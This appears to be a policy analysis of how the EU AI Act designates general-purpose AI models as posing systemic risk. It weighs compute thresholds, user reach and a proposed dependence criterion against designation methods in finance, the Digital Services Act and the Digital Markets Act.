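As developers find better data and training methods, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to regulation by compute. Over time, models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold can do what once only models above it could do.

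Erben and colleagues reply that developers have usually used these savings to train even larger models, so the largest training runs still show where the frontier is. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not every model that reaches a given level of ability. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which also moves with the frontier. However, such a threshold would miss a widely used model that is slightly behind the frontier.

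Distillation lets a developer transfer a large model's abilities to a small one without repeating the training that produced them. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses 10^24 FLOP to generate answers with it and 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on those answers. If the small model's total includes generating the answers but not training the large model, the total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

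Further training of an existing model can also take little compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which extra training on high-quality synthetic data raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%. The model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the extra training took about 2% of the compute originally used to train it. However, the gain was in one subject, and small models seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across many fields.

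A model can also become more capable through extra computation at run time. It may write out a long chain of intermediate steps, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. The 10^25 threshold does not count the compute that customers use this way. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but are not sufficient.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring both kinds of compute together, as a weighted sum of logarithms:

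capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(run-time compute)

The score uses logarithms, so multiplying run-time compute by ten always adds the same amount. But run-time compute depends on the customer, which makes it hard to use in a law about models. One customer may want an instant reply, while another may leave the same model working for an hour. For this reason, Erben and colleagues exclude compute that customers use after release, but they count run-time methods that a developer uses as part of training.

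They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one would include too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They accept that some smaller models may be dangerous and rely on designation under Article 51(1)(b) to deal with them, but they don't claim that a large number of users would be enough for a designation. Defenders of the compute threshold therefore also need good designation criteria, and would need them more if the threshold rose.

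### DeepSeek's models and the threshold

Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show how much a developer can achieve below 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek publishes the models and the two figures needed to estimate their training compute, the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four. This is the rule of thumb applied earlier to ESM3, except that here it counts only active parameters.

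DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

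A rough check based on the hardware gives a similar result. The survey reports that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. At the chips' theoretical speed of about 10^15 operations per second, that would be 10^25 FLOP. Training usually reaches 20% to 60% of that speed, which gives 2 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The range is imprecise, partly because V3 used a faster 8-bit number format for some of the work.

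Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train by the same formula, more than eleven times as much as V3. Yet when DeepSeek compared the two models after pre-training, V3 did much better on multilingual, coding and mathematics tests. The Act presumes that Llama, but not V3, has high-impact capabilities.

DeepSeek's 2026 models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), continue the pattern. The estimates below cover pre-training only.

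| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | up to 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 97% |

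V4-Pro is so close to the threshold that its status depends on the counting rules. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate versions of the model for fields such as mathematics and coding, then used them to teach a single model. Recital 111 counts this later training, which would put V4-Pro above 10^25 FLOP if it added only about 3% to the pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training. The same share would bring V4-Pro to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

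They also suggest that developers might leave out minor steps that together use less than 20% of the total. If the later training took 15%, V4-Pro would be at about 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP with everything counted and at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP without those steps, although its capabilities would be the same.

DeepSeek's V4-Flash is evidence that run-time reasoning can replace some training. It took about a quarter of V4-Pro's pre-training compute, but achieved comparable results on reasoning tasks when it reasoned for longer. It still did worse on tests of knowledge and on the most complex agent tasks.

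DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, shows how quickly training is becoming more efficient. Its base model was comparable in knowledge, reasoning and coding to that of V4-Pro, which took more than twice as much compute to train. DeepSeek reports that the finished model performs about as well as leading closed models on standard tests for agents, but is behind on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. The Commission could probably consider designating V4.1-Flash based on its capabilities alone, without user numbers.

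A user count would matter more for a less capable model such as V3, if enough European companies still use it. But there appears to be no public figure for how many EU businesses use V3 or any other model below the threshold. And because DeepSeek's models can be downloaded, even a popular one that is below the compute threshold can have very few registered business users.

There is no official count of models above the threshold because the Commission has not published its list. Erben and colleagues forecast the cumulative number for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026, and their ranges run from 25 to 2,007 models across the three dates. With so much uncertainty, nobody can say what share of widely used models is above 10^25 FLOP.

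The compute threshold may be covering a shrinking share of everyday AI use. Efficient models are often cheaper to run as well as to train, which gives companies a reason to prefer them for routine work. DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as a fast, affordable assistant for the daily work of a broad population. If cheap models spread fastest, more everyday use will come from models that the threshold does not cover.

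### Harms that add up across users

Röttger and colleagues study risks that exist only because many people use the same model. They exclude job losses from AI in general, for example, because those don't depend on which model is popular. A biased model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, or repeat gender stereotypes when helping to write a story. It might treat American customs as normal, which could make societies more alike and give non-American users worse service. It might also mislead people about climate change.

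Training compute does not indicate how many people a model influences. If one user in 1,000 changes their mind because of a model's political slant, that is five people among 5,000 users but 5,000 people among five million, which could be enough to decide a close local election.

A model's market share matters as well as its number of users, because slants in different models can cancel out. Suppose ten models have 500,000 users each, and five lean left and five lean right by the same amount. If they push 2,500 people each way, the net effect is zero. If all five million people used one model with the same degree of slant, it would push 5,000 people in one direction. Annex XIII does not mention market share.

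Röttger and colleagues think harms from wide use are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, because wide use alone does not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they are almost certain that these harms are already happening. The harms don't require bad intentions, since they result from ordinary questions and answers.

This is a strong claim for a study that reports no experiment on users. Popular models almost certainly have biases, but that doesn't show that those biases noticeably change what people believe. A good test would randomly assign people to differently slanted versions of a model and measure their views before and some weeks after.

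A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which Hacker and colleagues cite, found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or misleading information between 17% and 33% of the time. The publishers had specialised these tools for lawyers, so such errors also occur in products made for professional use. The study did not measure how often lawyers believed the false answers.

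An earlier study of references for medical reviews, also cited by Hacker and colleagues, found that 40% of GPT-3.5's answers were false, compared with 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows how wider use can offset a more capable model's lower error rate. If everyone asked the same number of questions, GPT-4 would produce as many false answers in total as GPT-3.5 if it had about 1.4 times as many users.

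Hacker and colleagues describe the research on model size and bias as mixed. Training with human feedback can reduce some explicit biases in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models. A regulator therefore can't assume that models above the compute threshold are more or less biased than those below it. A user count is at least relevant to bias, because it measures how many people receive a model's answers.

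### Counting users and counting losses

User numbers are a worse guide to total harm when the harm to each user varies widely. Suppose 200 hospitals use model A to help run their operations, and 40,000 small firms use model B to help with paperwork. If the models stopped working for a day, each hospital would lose €500,000 and each firm would lose €500. The total loss would be 200 × €500,000 = €100 million for model A and 40,000 × €500 = €20 million for model B, even though model B has 200 times as many users.

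Model B is 200 times as important as model A when measured by number of users, but only a fifth as important when measured by losses. If all the firms were registered and established in the EU, the Commission would have to presume under point (f) of Annex XIII that model B has a high impact on the internal market. The presumption would not apply to model A, because its 200 business users are 2% of the required number.

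The comparison also depends on how often each model fails. If model A failed once every ten years and model B once a year, the average annual loss would be €10 million for model A and €20 million for model B, and ranking them by user count would give the right order. The annual average is a reasonable figure to consider, since risk under the Act depends on probability as well as severity, but it leaves out an important difference between the two models. Ambulances can go to the next hospital when one hospital's systems fail, but if 200 fail on the same day, there may be no working hospital nearby and some patients may die.

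Counting people instead of businesses would not solve this. If 1,000 staff at each hospital used model A and three at each firm used model B, model A would have 200,000 users and model B 120,000. Model A would rank first, but only because hospitals employ many people. If model A instead ran on a server and controlled the oxygen supply without staff typing questions into it, it might have only a few hundred users.

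Röttger and colleagues note that a model may also pose systemic risk because of where people deploy it, such as in infrastructure, healthcare or finance, but they exclude this from their study. They also assume that the authority knows nothing about the content of people's requests, so even if every company reported accurate figures under their proposal, it could not tell a request about a patient's medicine from a request for a birthday poem.

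In a related criticism, Hacker and colleagues argue that the compute threshold may overlook smaller AI systems that are deeply integrated into critical infrastructure, while including compute-intensive models that few institutions rely on. A user count can help identify the large models that are rarely used. It may be no better than compute at identifying the small systems, because power grids and payment systems have few operators.

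### Four levels of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it usually means the danger that a whole system breaks down, not just one of its parts. Hacker and colleagues adapt this idea to AI, assessing whether a risk is systemic by its scale, whether it harms society beyond the sum of individual harms, whether the damage is reversible, and how far failures can spread through connected systems. A user count is mainly evidence of scale.

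They then describe four levels at which systemic risk can arise.

- **A single model.** Hundreds of products may rely on the same model, so that one bias affects hiring, lending and the moderation of online content at the same time.
- **Several models.** Different institutions may use models with similar training data, which then fail together. In a financial crisis, for example, such models could all advise selling at once.
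- **A model and a platform.** A social network can spread a model's harmful outputs. The example they give is Grok, which produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at scale, on the network X.
- **A model and an institution.** An AI system may become part of how a police force, bank or government makes decisions. A system that predicts crime from biased records, for instance, can send more police to the same neighbourhoods year after year.

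User counts are best suited to risks from a single model, provided that they include the users of products built on it. They work poorly for risks from several models, because the Commission would assess each model separately. If 12 banks used 12 similar models, one each, every model might have only one business user, but all 12 models could make the same mistake at the same time. Training compute has the same weakness because it also describes only one model.

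The number of people who use an image generator is also a poor measure of the harm its images cause on a social network, because one user can make an image that a million people see. Röttger and colleagues leave those viewers out of their count.

User counts are least useful for models used inside institutions. A police force counts as one business user at most, but its decisions may affect a whole city of people who don't use the model. Many crime-prediction systems are not general-purpose models, so they couldn't be designated anyway, and the Act covers many of these uses through its separate rules for high-risk systems. That still leaves a gap for general-purpose models that many institutions use in ways the high-risk rules don't cover.

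### Reach as one factor in a wider assessment

Supporters of a reach criterion can reply that user numbers are only one factor the Commission must weigh. It could decline to designate a model that serves 40,000 small firms if it found the likely harm trivial, and it could find that a hospital model with only 200 business users has a high impact on the internal market.

This reply works better for the small firms' model than for the hospitals' model. The Commission loses some time if a high count leads it to examine a harmless model, but it may never begin the wider assessment of a dangerous model with a low count. The provider has no duty to report that hospitals depend on its model, and none of the seven criteria expressly requires the Commission to check for such dependence.

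Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that a model can look safe in general capability tests and still be risky because of its harmful tendencies, its deployment context or the scale of its use. He suggests reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that are above a capability threshold or that companies intend to deploy in high-risk fields. The hospital model would qualify for these tests because of its field, regardless of its number of users. But the Commission would still have to learn of the intended deployment, and a provider may not know every field in which its customers use a general-purpose model.

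No user count exists before a model is released, which matters more for some harms than for others. For help with biological weapons, a later count may come too late, because a single user could do great harm in the first week. The delay matters less for biases that change opinions over years. If a chatbot took three months to reach two million users and the Commission took another six to designate its model, most of that harm would probably still be preventable. An outage at 200 hospitals, by contrast, could happen in any month, including the first.

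User counts are also easier to forecast for companies that already have large audiences. A company that puts a new model into a chatbot with 20 million users knows before release that the model will be widely used. Its forecast could be about as reliable as an estimate of training compute. A start-up with no customers can't make such a forecast, but it is less likely to reach millions of people in its first month.

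A reach criterion would also require more from the AI Office. Röttger and colleagues point out that its staff would need expertise in both dangerous capabilities and social effects such as bias, and that more providers would have to comply. Erben and colleagues recommend a higher compute threshold partly because regulators can examine only a limited number of models thoroughly. If the AI Office could properly assess 20 models a year, adding a popular model with modest capabilities would displace a more capable one unless the office hired more staff.

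## How other regimes designate by reach and by dependence

Other regulators also decide which companies need closer supervision because their failure would harm many people or firms. For online platforms, the EU uses reach, measured by the number of users. Financial supervisors rely more on dependence, which they assess by examining who relies on a service, for which functions, and how easily those users could replace it.

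### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Providers must publish their own figures every six months, and the Commission can ask how they calculated them. Once a service reaches the threshold, the Commission must designate it, without first assessing whether it is dangerous. The service keeps that status until it has been below the threshold for a full year.

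On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives only one ground, that the service had declared at least 45 million monthly users. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT's search function was about 159.1 million (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*), about three and a half times the threshold.

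Such a number can grow fast. In earlier reports, OpenAI gave 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. The Commission took most of a year to designate a service that was already far above the threshold. The count was simple, but the Commission also had to decide what kind of service a chatbot is.

The Commission chose to designate ChatGPT as a "search engine", and the 159.1 million are people who used it to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say these are only some of its EU users, since many conversations involve no search. The Commission describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" and does not appear to have separated its functions in the decision. OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027, but how far these duties cover ordinary chat is unsettled.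 Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that chat may count as a "related system" of the search engine, in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too.

The online fashion shop Zalando has litigated a similar problem. It sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only hosting the other sellers makes it a platform. Zalando argued that about 31 million of its 83 million monthly users should count. In September 2025, the EU's General Court let the Commission count all 83 million, because Zalando could not show which users had seen only its own goods. If the Commission applied the same approach to AI models, it could count all of a provider's accounts as business users when the provider could not separate business accounts from private ones.

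The Digital Services Act applies to a service regardless of which model runs inside it. OpenAI could replace every model behind ChatGPT without affecting the designation, and a bank that uses the same models through an API isn't counted in the 159.1 million. The figure is good evidence that at least one of OpenAI's models has a very large audience, but the Commission couldn't use it unadjusted in an Annex XIII assessment of a particular model.

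Counting users suits the Digital Services Act well because most of the harms it addresses, such as illegal content or interference in elections, grow with the audience. Hacker and colleagues think this Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The Digital Services Act lists kinds of harm and does not require them to come from the most advanced technology. But a service with 44 million users is exempt from the extra duties, whatever its users rely on it for.

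### Technology suppliers to finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It deals with the danger that a supplier's computers fail and take part of the financial system down with them. Under Article 31, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly designate "critical" suppliers, using four criteria:

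- the effect that a large-scale failure of the supplier would have on financial services, given how many firms use it and the value of their assets;
- the importance of the firms that rely on it, including how many of them are systemically important banks;
- how far firms rely on it for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors;
- its substitutability, meaning whether real alternatives exist and how hard it would be to move data and work to one of them.

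The number of customers matters only as part of the first criterion. In a delegated regulation of 2024, the Commission set numerical tests for an initial screening. These include whether the supplier supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in a category, such as insurers, and whether those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets. One globally important bank can be enough to meet the criterion on important firms. The authorities then assess the remaining suppliers more closely, including how severe an interruption would be.

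Using shares within a category avoids a weakness of the threshold of 10,000 business users in Annex XIII, which no supplier can reach within a category of fewer than 10,000 firms. In a category of 40 firms, a supplier needs only four customers to reach a 10% share.

The data come from registers that every financial firm must keep of its contracts with technology suppliers. Each firm must mark the contracts that support critical or important functions. For these, it rates how hard the supplier would be to replace, on a scale from easily substitutable to not substitutable, and records whether it has an exit plan. National supervisors pass the registers on. Suppliers know who their customers are but not how badly those customers would cope without them, so a regulator could not measure dependence by asking only suppliers.

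The authorities collected the first registers by the end of April 2025, gave those they had selected six weeks to object, and published a list of 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025. The law requires them to update it every year. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the software company SAP, the data service Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom, and Equinix, which runs data centres. Few bank customers have heard of Equinix, and it would rank low by number of end-users.

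No company on the first list mainly develops AI models. Banks often use AI models through a cloud company, so the supervisors may oversee the cloud company without designating the model's developer. If the model gave bad advice while the cloud service worked perfectly, that oversight might not reveal the fault.

### How the Basel Committee scores banks

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, uses a more mathematical method to identify globally important banks. It scores them on five categories, each worth 20%: size, interconnectedness with other financial firms, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. Most categories combine several indicators. Substitutability, for example, covers payments, trading volume, help with issuing shares and bonds, and assets the bank holds in custody for others.

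For each indicator, the Committee divides a bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 1% of the total scores 100. The Committee then averages the five category scores, and a bank with an average of 130 or more counts as globally important. National supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank that scores below 130.

The two invented banks below show how this works. The first is a large lender that operates mostly in its home country. The second is a custodian, which keeps securities safe for investment funds and settles their trades.

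| Category | Large lender | Custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 300 | 50 |
| Interconnectedness | 70 | 120 |
| Substitutability | 40 | 500 |
| Complexity | 50 | 30 |
| Cross-border activity | 60 | 110 |
| **Average** | **104** | **162** |

The lender is six times as large, but only the custodian qualifies. State Street, an American custodian, has likewise long been on the actual list, although it is much smaller than many banks that are not. The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500, the custodian's score in this example, so that this category can't dominate the result. Banks report the figures to their supervisors every year, and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, publishes the list. The November 2025 list has 29 banks.

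The equal weights are a convention, since nobody has shown that size matters exactly as much as complexity. But the method lets a bank calculate its own score and dispute a specific number, an advantage that Annex XIII lacks.

Copying the bank formula for AI models now would be a mistake. A relative score requires a total for the whole market, and there are no figures for how much hospital or electricity work runs on each model. The formula also measures what would happen if a bank collapsed, but AI models can do damage while running normally, by giving the same wrong answer to everyone.

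### The Amazon and Microsoft cloud investigations

The Digital Markets Act combines both approaches, because the Commission can also designate a gatekeeper that does not meet both user thresholds, after a market investigation. It did this in April 2024 with iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system. The case was fairly easy, since iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users and was close to the end-user threshold.

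Cloud services are harder to designate by user numbers. On 18 November 2025, the day the financial authorities published their list, the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud services in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025), neither met the thresholds for size, user number and market position. They probably missed the user threshold because the law counts only people who pay for a cloud service as its end users. Someone who watches a film streamed from Amazon's servers would then not count as an AWS user, even though they depend on those servers to watch it.

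The Commission took the preliminary view in June 2026 that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should both be designated. Its reasons, given in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), are mostly about dependence. Both services appear to have entrenched customers, high switching costs and a market position that has lasted for years, and their investments seem to have far outpaced their competitors'. AI tools and partnerships have also become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and the two companies appear to keep much of the new demand that AI creates. The Commission had gathered evidence from business users and competitors, with help from the Dutch competition authority.

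AWS objects that the EU already regulates cloud services through its Data Act and that more rules could deter investment, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google's cloud business, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026). Microsoft's complaint illustrates a drawback of qualitative designation. The Commission has to explain each omission, whereas a numerical threshold lets a company see why its rival is not covered.

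The Commission hoped to finish both cases within 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Launches DMA Investigation into US Hyperscalers over Market Power* (2025). Stan relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a decision for November 2026 but that the date could slip. It did slip. Dobler (2026) reported in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen* that the Commission still wanted to impose the extra duties at the end of November. Pritchard (2026) reported in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that on 6 December two unnamed sources expected both designations, but the Commission had not confirmed them.

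There is no final decision yet, and no court has reviewed the reasoning. Still, the Commission has been willing to argue that a service is indispensable when its user numbers fall short. It could do so because the Digital Markets Act lists switching costs and lock-in among its factors, which Annex XIII does not. Without standing data, the Commission has spent more than a year on two services, while the financial authorities needed less than seven months to go from registers to a list that included both companies' cloud businesses. The questions differ, since the Commission is examining market power and the financial authorities examined the consequences of a failure, but ready-made registers must have saved a lot of time.

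### A dependence criterion for AI models

A new point in Annex XIII could read: "the extent to which operators of essential services rely on the model, directly or through other products, for functions whose failure would endanger health, safety or the supply of those services, and how quickly they could replace it." "Essential services" could be defined as in existing EU law on critical infrastructure, which covers sectors including energy, health, transport and water.

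The Commission would need four kinds of information, and no single company has all of them.

| Information | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Which operators use the model | The model's provider for direct customers; hosts and downstream providers for the rest |
| What they use it for | The operators, and partly the downstream providers |
| What happens if it stops or gives wrong answers | The operators and the authorities that supervise them |
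| How long it would take to replace | The operators and their software suppliers |

Suppose the only users of a model are 12 hospitals and three electricity grid operators, and the model is below the compute threshold and less capable than the most advanced models. It has at most 15 registered business users, or 0.15% of the number in point (f). If the hospitals and grid operators all bought it as part of products from two software firms, it may have only two registered business users.

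The hospitals use the model to draft letters to patients' family doctors. If it became unavailable, doctors would write the letters themselves, and the hospitals could have another model running within a week. These hospitals are also a tiny share of those in the EU. A misstated dose in a letter could still hurt someone, but the hospitals' reliance on the model gives the Commission little reason to designate it.

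The three grid operators use the same model in their control rooms to sort incoming alarms and suggest which faults to deal with first. Suppose the EU has 30 such operators and these three carry 18% of its electricity. If the Commission borrowed the two 10% tests from finance and replaced assets with electricity, the three operators would meet both. A replacement model would need six months of testing before anyone trusted it in a storm. On these facts, these three customers are enough for the model to meet the dependence criterion.

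The result would be reversed if the control rooms still had their old alarm software and staff practised with it every month, because an outage would then be only a nuisance. So besides listing the grid operators that use the model, the Commission would have to ask about both fallbacks and other suppliers.

Substitutability is also less useful for errors than for outages. If the model ranked a certain kind of alarm too low, all three control rooms could overlook the same fault on the same night, and a spare model would not help until somebody noticed. If the operators run their own copies of a downloadable model, the developer can go bankrupt without interrupting service, but any flaw in the parameters is in every copy. A criterion for AI should therefore cover how operators check the model's answers, which the financial criteria don't directly address.

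The AI Act already has rules for this case, since AI systems that act as safety components in electricity supply are high-risk. Those rules apply mainly to the company that makes the alarm system and the operators that use it. The company and the operators may not know how the underlying model was trained or that the other two operators use it. The overlap is a reason to set a high bar for designation, but the criterion still has a purpose.

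### The missing registers

The most practical objection is that finance has registers of suppliers and AI does not. Without them, the Commission might have only anecdotes as evidence of dependence, and might designate models because they were in the news after an incident such as a power cut. Hacker and colleagues give a deeper reason for caution. They argue that financial markets are complicated but operate within fairly well-defined rules on capital, whereas AI products consist of many parts that outsiders can't easily inspect. A hospital may not know which model its software uses, and the supplier may switch models overnight.

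But finance didn't always have these registers either. The act that created the designation power also created the duty to keep them. Before the act applied, the three authorities surveyed about 1,600 financial firms and found some 15,000 direct technology suppliers. In a 2024 trial, only 6.5% of the registers they analysed passed every data check. They published a list of critical suppliers less than a year later, so a register can become useful even if its early versions are poor.

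The AI Office could also start by surveying critical operators, which member states already have to identify in sectors such as energy and health. In the grid example, 30 letters would cover the whole category. The office could ask short questions about which AI products the operator uses in essential functions, which model each contains, and what staff would do without it. Operators that didn't know the model could ask their supplier. Hospitals are much more numerous, so the office would have to survey a sample of them.

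Some of this information could come sooner from the financial sector. A bank that buys access to a model under contract would normally have to enter the supplier in its register, and for critical functions the register also covers important subcontractors. The entries identify companies and services but may not name the model, so they would show how many banks rely on a developer but perhaps not which of its models they use. The AI Office would also need the financial authorities to share the data.

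These replies answer the objection for sectors with few operators and active supervisors. They are weaker for users such as tens of thousands of medical practices, whose software may route each question to a different model. For such users, a simple count may remain the best evidence available.

### Can the Commission add the criterion itself?

Article 52(4), in the text from the European Commission, lets the Commission amend Annex XIII only by "specifying and updating the criteria". It is doubtful whether adding a criterion counts as specifying or updating.

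The rest of the Act suggests that the Commission's power to amend Annex XIII does not include adding criteria. Article 7 lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses "by adding or modifying" entries, and Article 6 lets it add new conditions to an exemption from the high-risk rules. Lawmakers could have used similar wording for Annex XIII but did not. The Court of Justice has also read such powers closely. In 2016, it annulled a Commission regulation on transport funding because a power to give "detail" to funding priorities did not allow the Commission to insert them into the law itself. A power to specify is similar because it also fills in what lawmakers decided.

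The Commission has a better argument under the word "updating". Keeping a list current can require adding to it, and if businesses come to depend on models in ways nobody foresaw in 2023, a list that omits dependence is out of date. The new point would also be only one of eight factors and would not designate any model by itself. A court might accept this, but the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council, and whether to give a developer extra duties because a few grid operators rely on its model looks like a political choice. Hacker and colleagues also cite the scholar Palumbo's concern that the AI Act's vague idea of systemic risk already delegates a great deal of discretion, with a weaker democratic basis than the explicit mandates and indicators in finance.

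The Commission would be safer specifying point (f), where the Act leaves "reach" undefined. A delegated act could define it to include the people and firms served by essential operators that rely on the model. The three grid operators might then add tens of millions of people. This definition stretches the ordinary meaning of "reach" and would count the indirect exposure that Röttger and colleagues exclude, but limiting it to essential functions that are hard to replace would keep it from covering almost everyone.

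Even this would leave two gaps that a delegated act on Annex XIII can't close. Article 3(65) would still tie systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a model behind the frontier could challenge the model's designation even if many control rooms relied on it. And an annex of criteria can't oblige hospitals, grid operators or software firms to keep a register. The Commission can also amend the documentation requirements for model providers in the light of technological developments, and might use that power to make them record known customers in critical sectors, but those records would cover only direct customers. A register like the one in finance needs new legislation, which could also add the dependence criterion and change the definition of systemic risk.

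## Whether the duties that follow designation fit the risks of wide use

A better criterion would help only if the resulting duties reduce the harm that justified designation. Those duties are the same for every systemic-risk model. In its questions and answers, the European Commission gives one list of duties for both very capable models and models that affect the internal market in some other way.

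Suppose the Commission designates a language model that is somewhat behind the frontier. In the EU, 50,000 firms use it to write letters and sort customer complaints, and 40 hospitals use it, through another company's software, to rank referrals by urgency. The model is slightly more likely to mark a complaint as unfounded if the customer writes imperfect German. It also sometimes ranks an urgent patient too low. The hospitals would struggle if it went offline.

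### What designation adds

The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the duties that designation adds to those in Articles 53 and 54. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

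The duty to assess risks covers risks from a model's use as well as its development, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. That suits a model designated for its reach, but the duty applies only to systemic risks, which the Act defines as tied to high-impact capabilities.

Designation also ends an open-source model's exemption from the two documentation duties, as a chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows. This could be one of the more useful effects for the hospitals, because the company that makes their software would be entitled to a description of what the model can and can't do. Providers of closed models have both duties even without designation.

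### Reach in the Code of Practice

Providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply, so its wording largely determines what these general duties mean in practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted, names four risks that every provider following it must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
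- loss of human control over a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do.

All four risks depend mainly on what a model can do. Manipulation comes closest to the risks of wide use, because the Code mentions the targeting of large populations. But if a model accidentally treats some customers' complaints unfairly, that involves no strategy or attempt to change anyone's beliefs.

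Other risks can enter the assessment through a separate process, in which the provider lists possible risks, considers their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. Appendix 1 of the Code gives examples, including risks to non-discrimination, democratic processes and critical infrastructure. It also lists possible sources of risk, such as discriminatory bias, false statements, unreliable performance, and the number of business users and end-users, including people who use products built on the model. Under one of the Code's recitals, providers should also consider current adoption rates when they identify risks.

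The difficulty is that the Code treats a risk's being specific to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of systemic risk, but its growth with a model's reach as only a "contributing" one. A provider could therefore list the unfair handling of complaints as a risk, note that it affects the customers of 50,000 firms, and then drop it because older and weaker models also handle complaints unfairly.

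Hacker and colleagues call this treatment of discrimination and false statements a fundamental rights gap. They still conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the Act, partly because the most advanced models are likely to have the most varied uses. That reason doesn't apply to the model in the example, which is popular but not advanced. They also overstate the Code when they write that it requires providers to evaluate false statements. The Code lists false statements as a possible source of risk, and a provider may consider a source and find no systemic risk.

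Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the Code and judged that its commitments were compatible with risks from reach but did little to address them. That judgment still holds for the final text. The four named risks remain tied to capabilities, and the line about user numbers is almost unchanged. The treatment of non-discrimination and democratic processes has improved slightly. The third draft offered these for "potential consideration", whereas under the final Code, providers will draw on them when they compile their list.

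Later material from the Commission has not clearly moved the Code towards covering risks from reach. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), published in October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, not which risks count. The Commission's page about the Code (European Commission, 2025) equates systemic risks with "risks from the most advanced models", while its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* refers to the "most advanced/impactful models".

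In a statement published with the Code, the experts who led its drafting explained that they had written it for only about 5 to 15 providers. They asked the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. If the Commission did so, a provider whose model was designated for its reach would have to look for those risks, but not for the risks of wide use that led to the designation.

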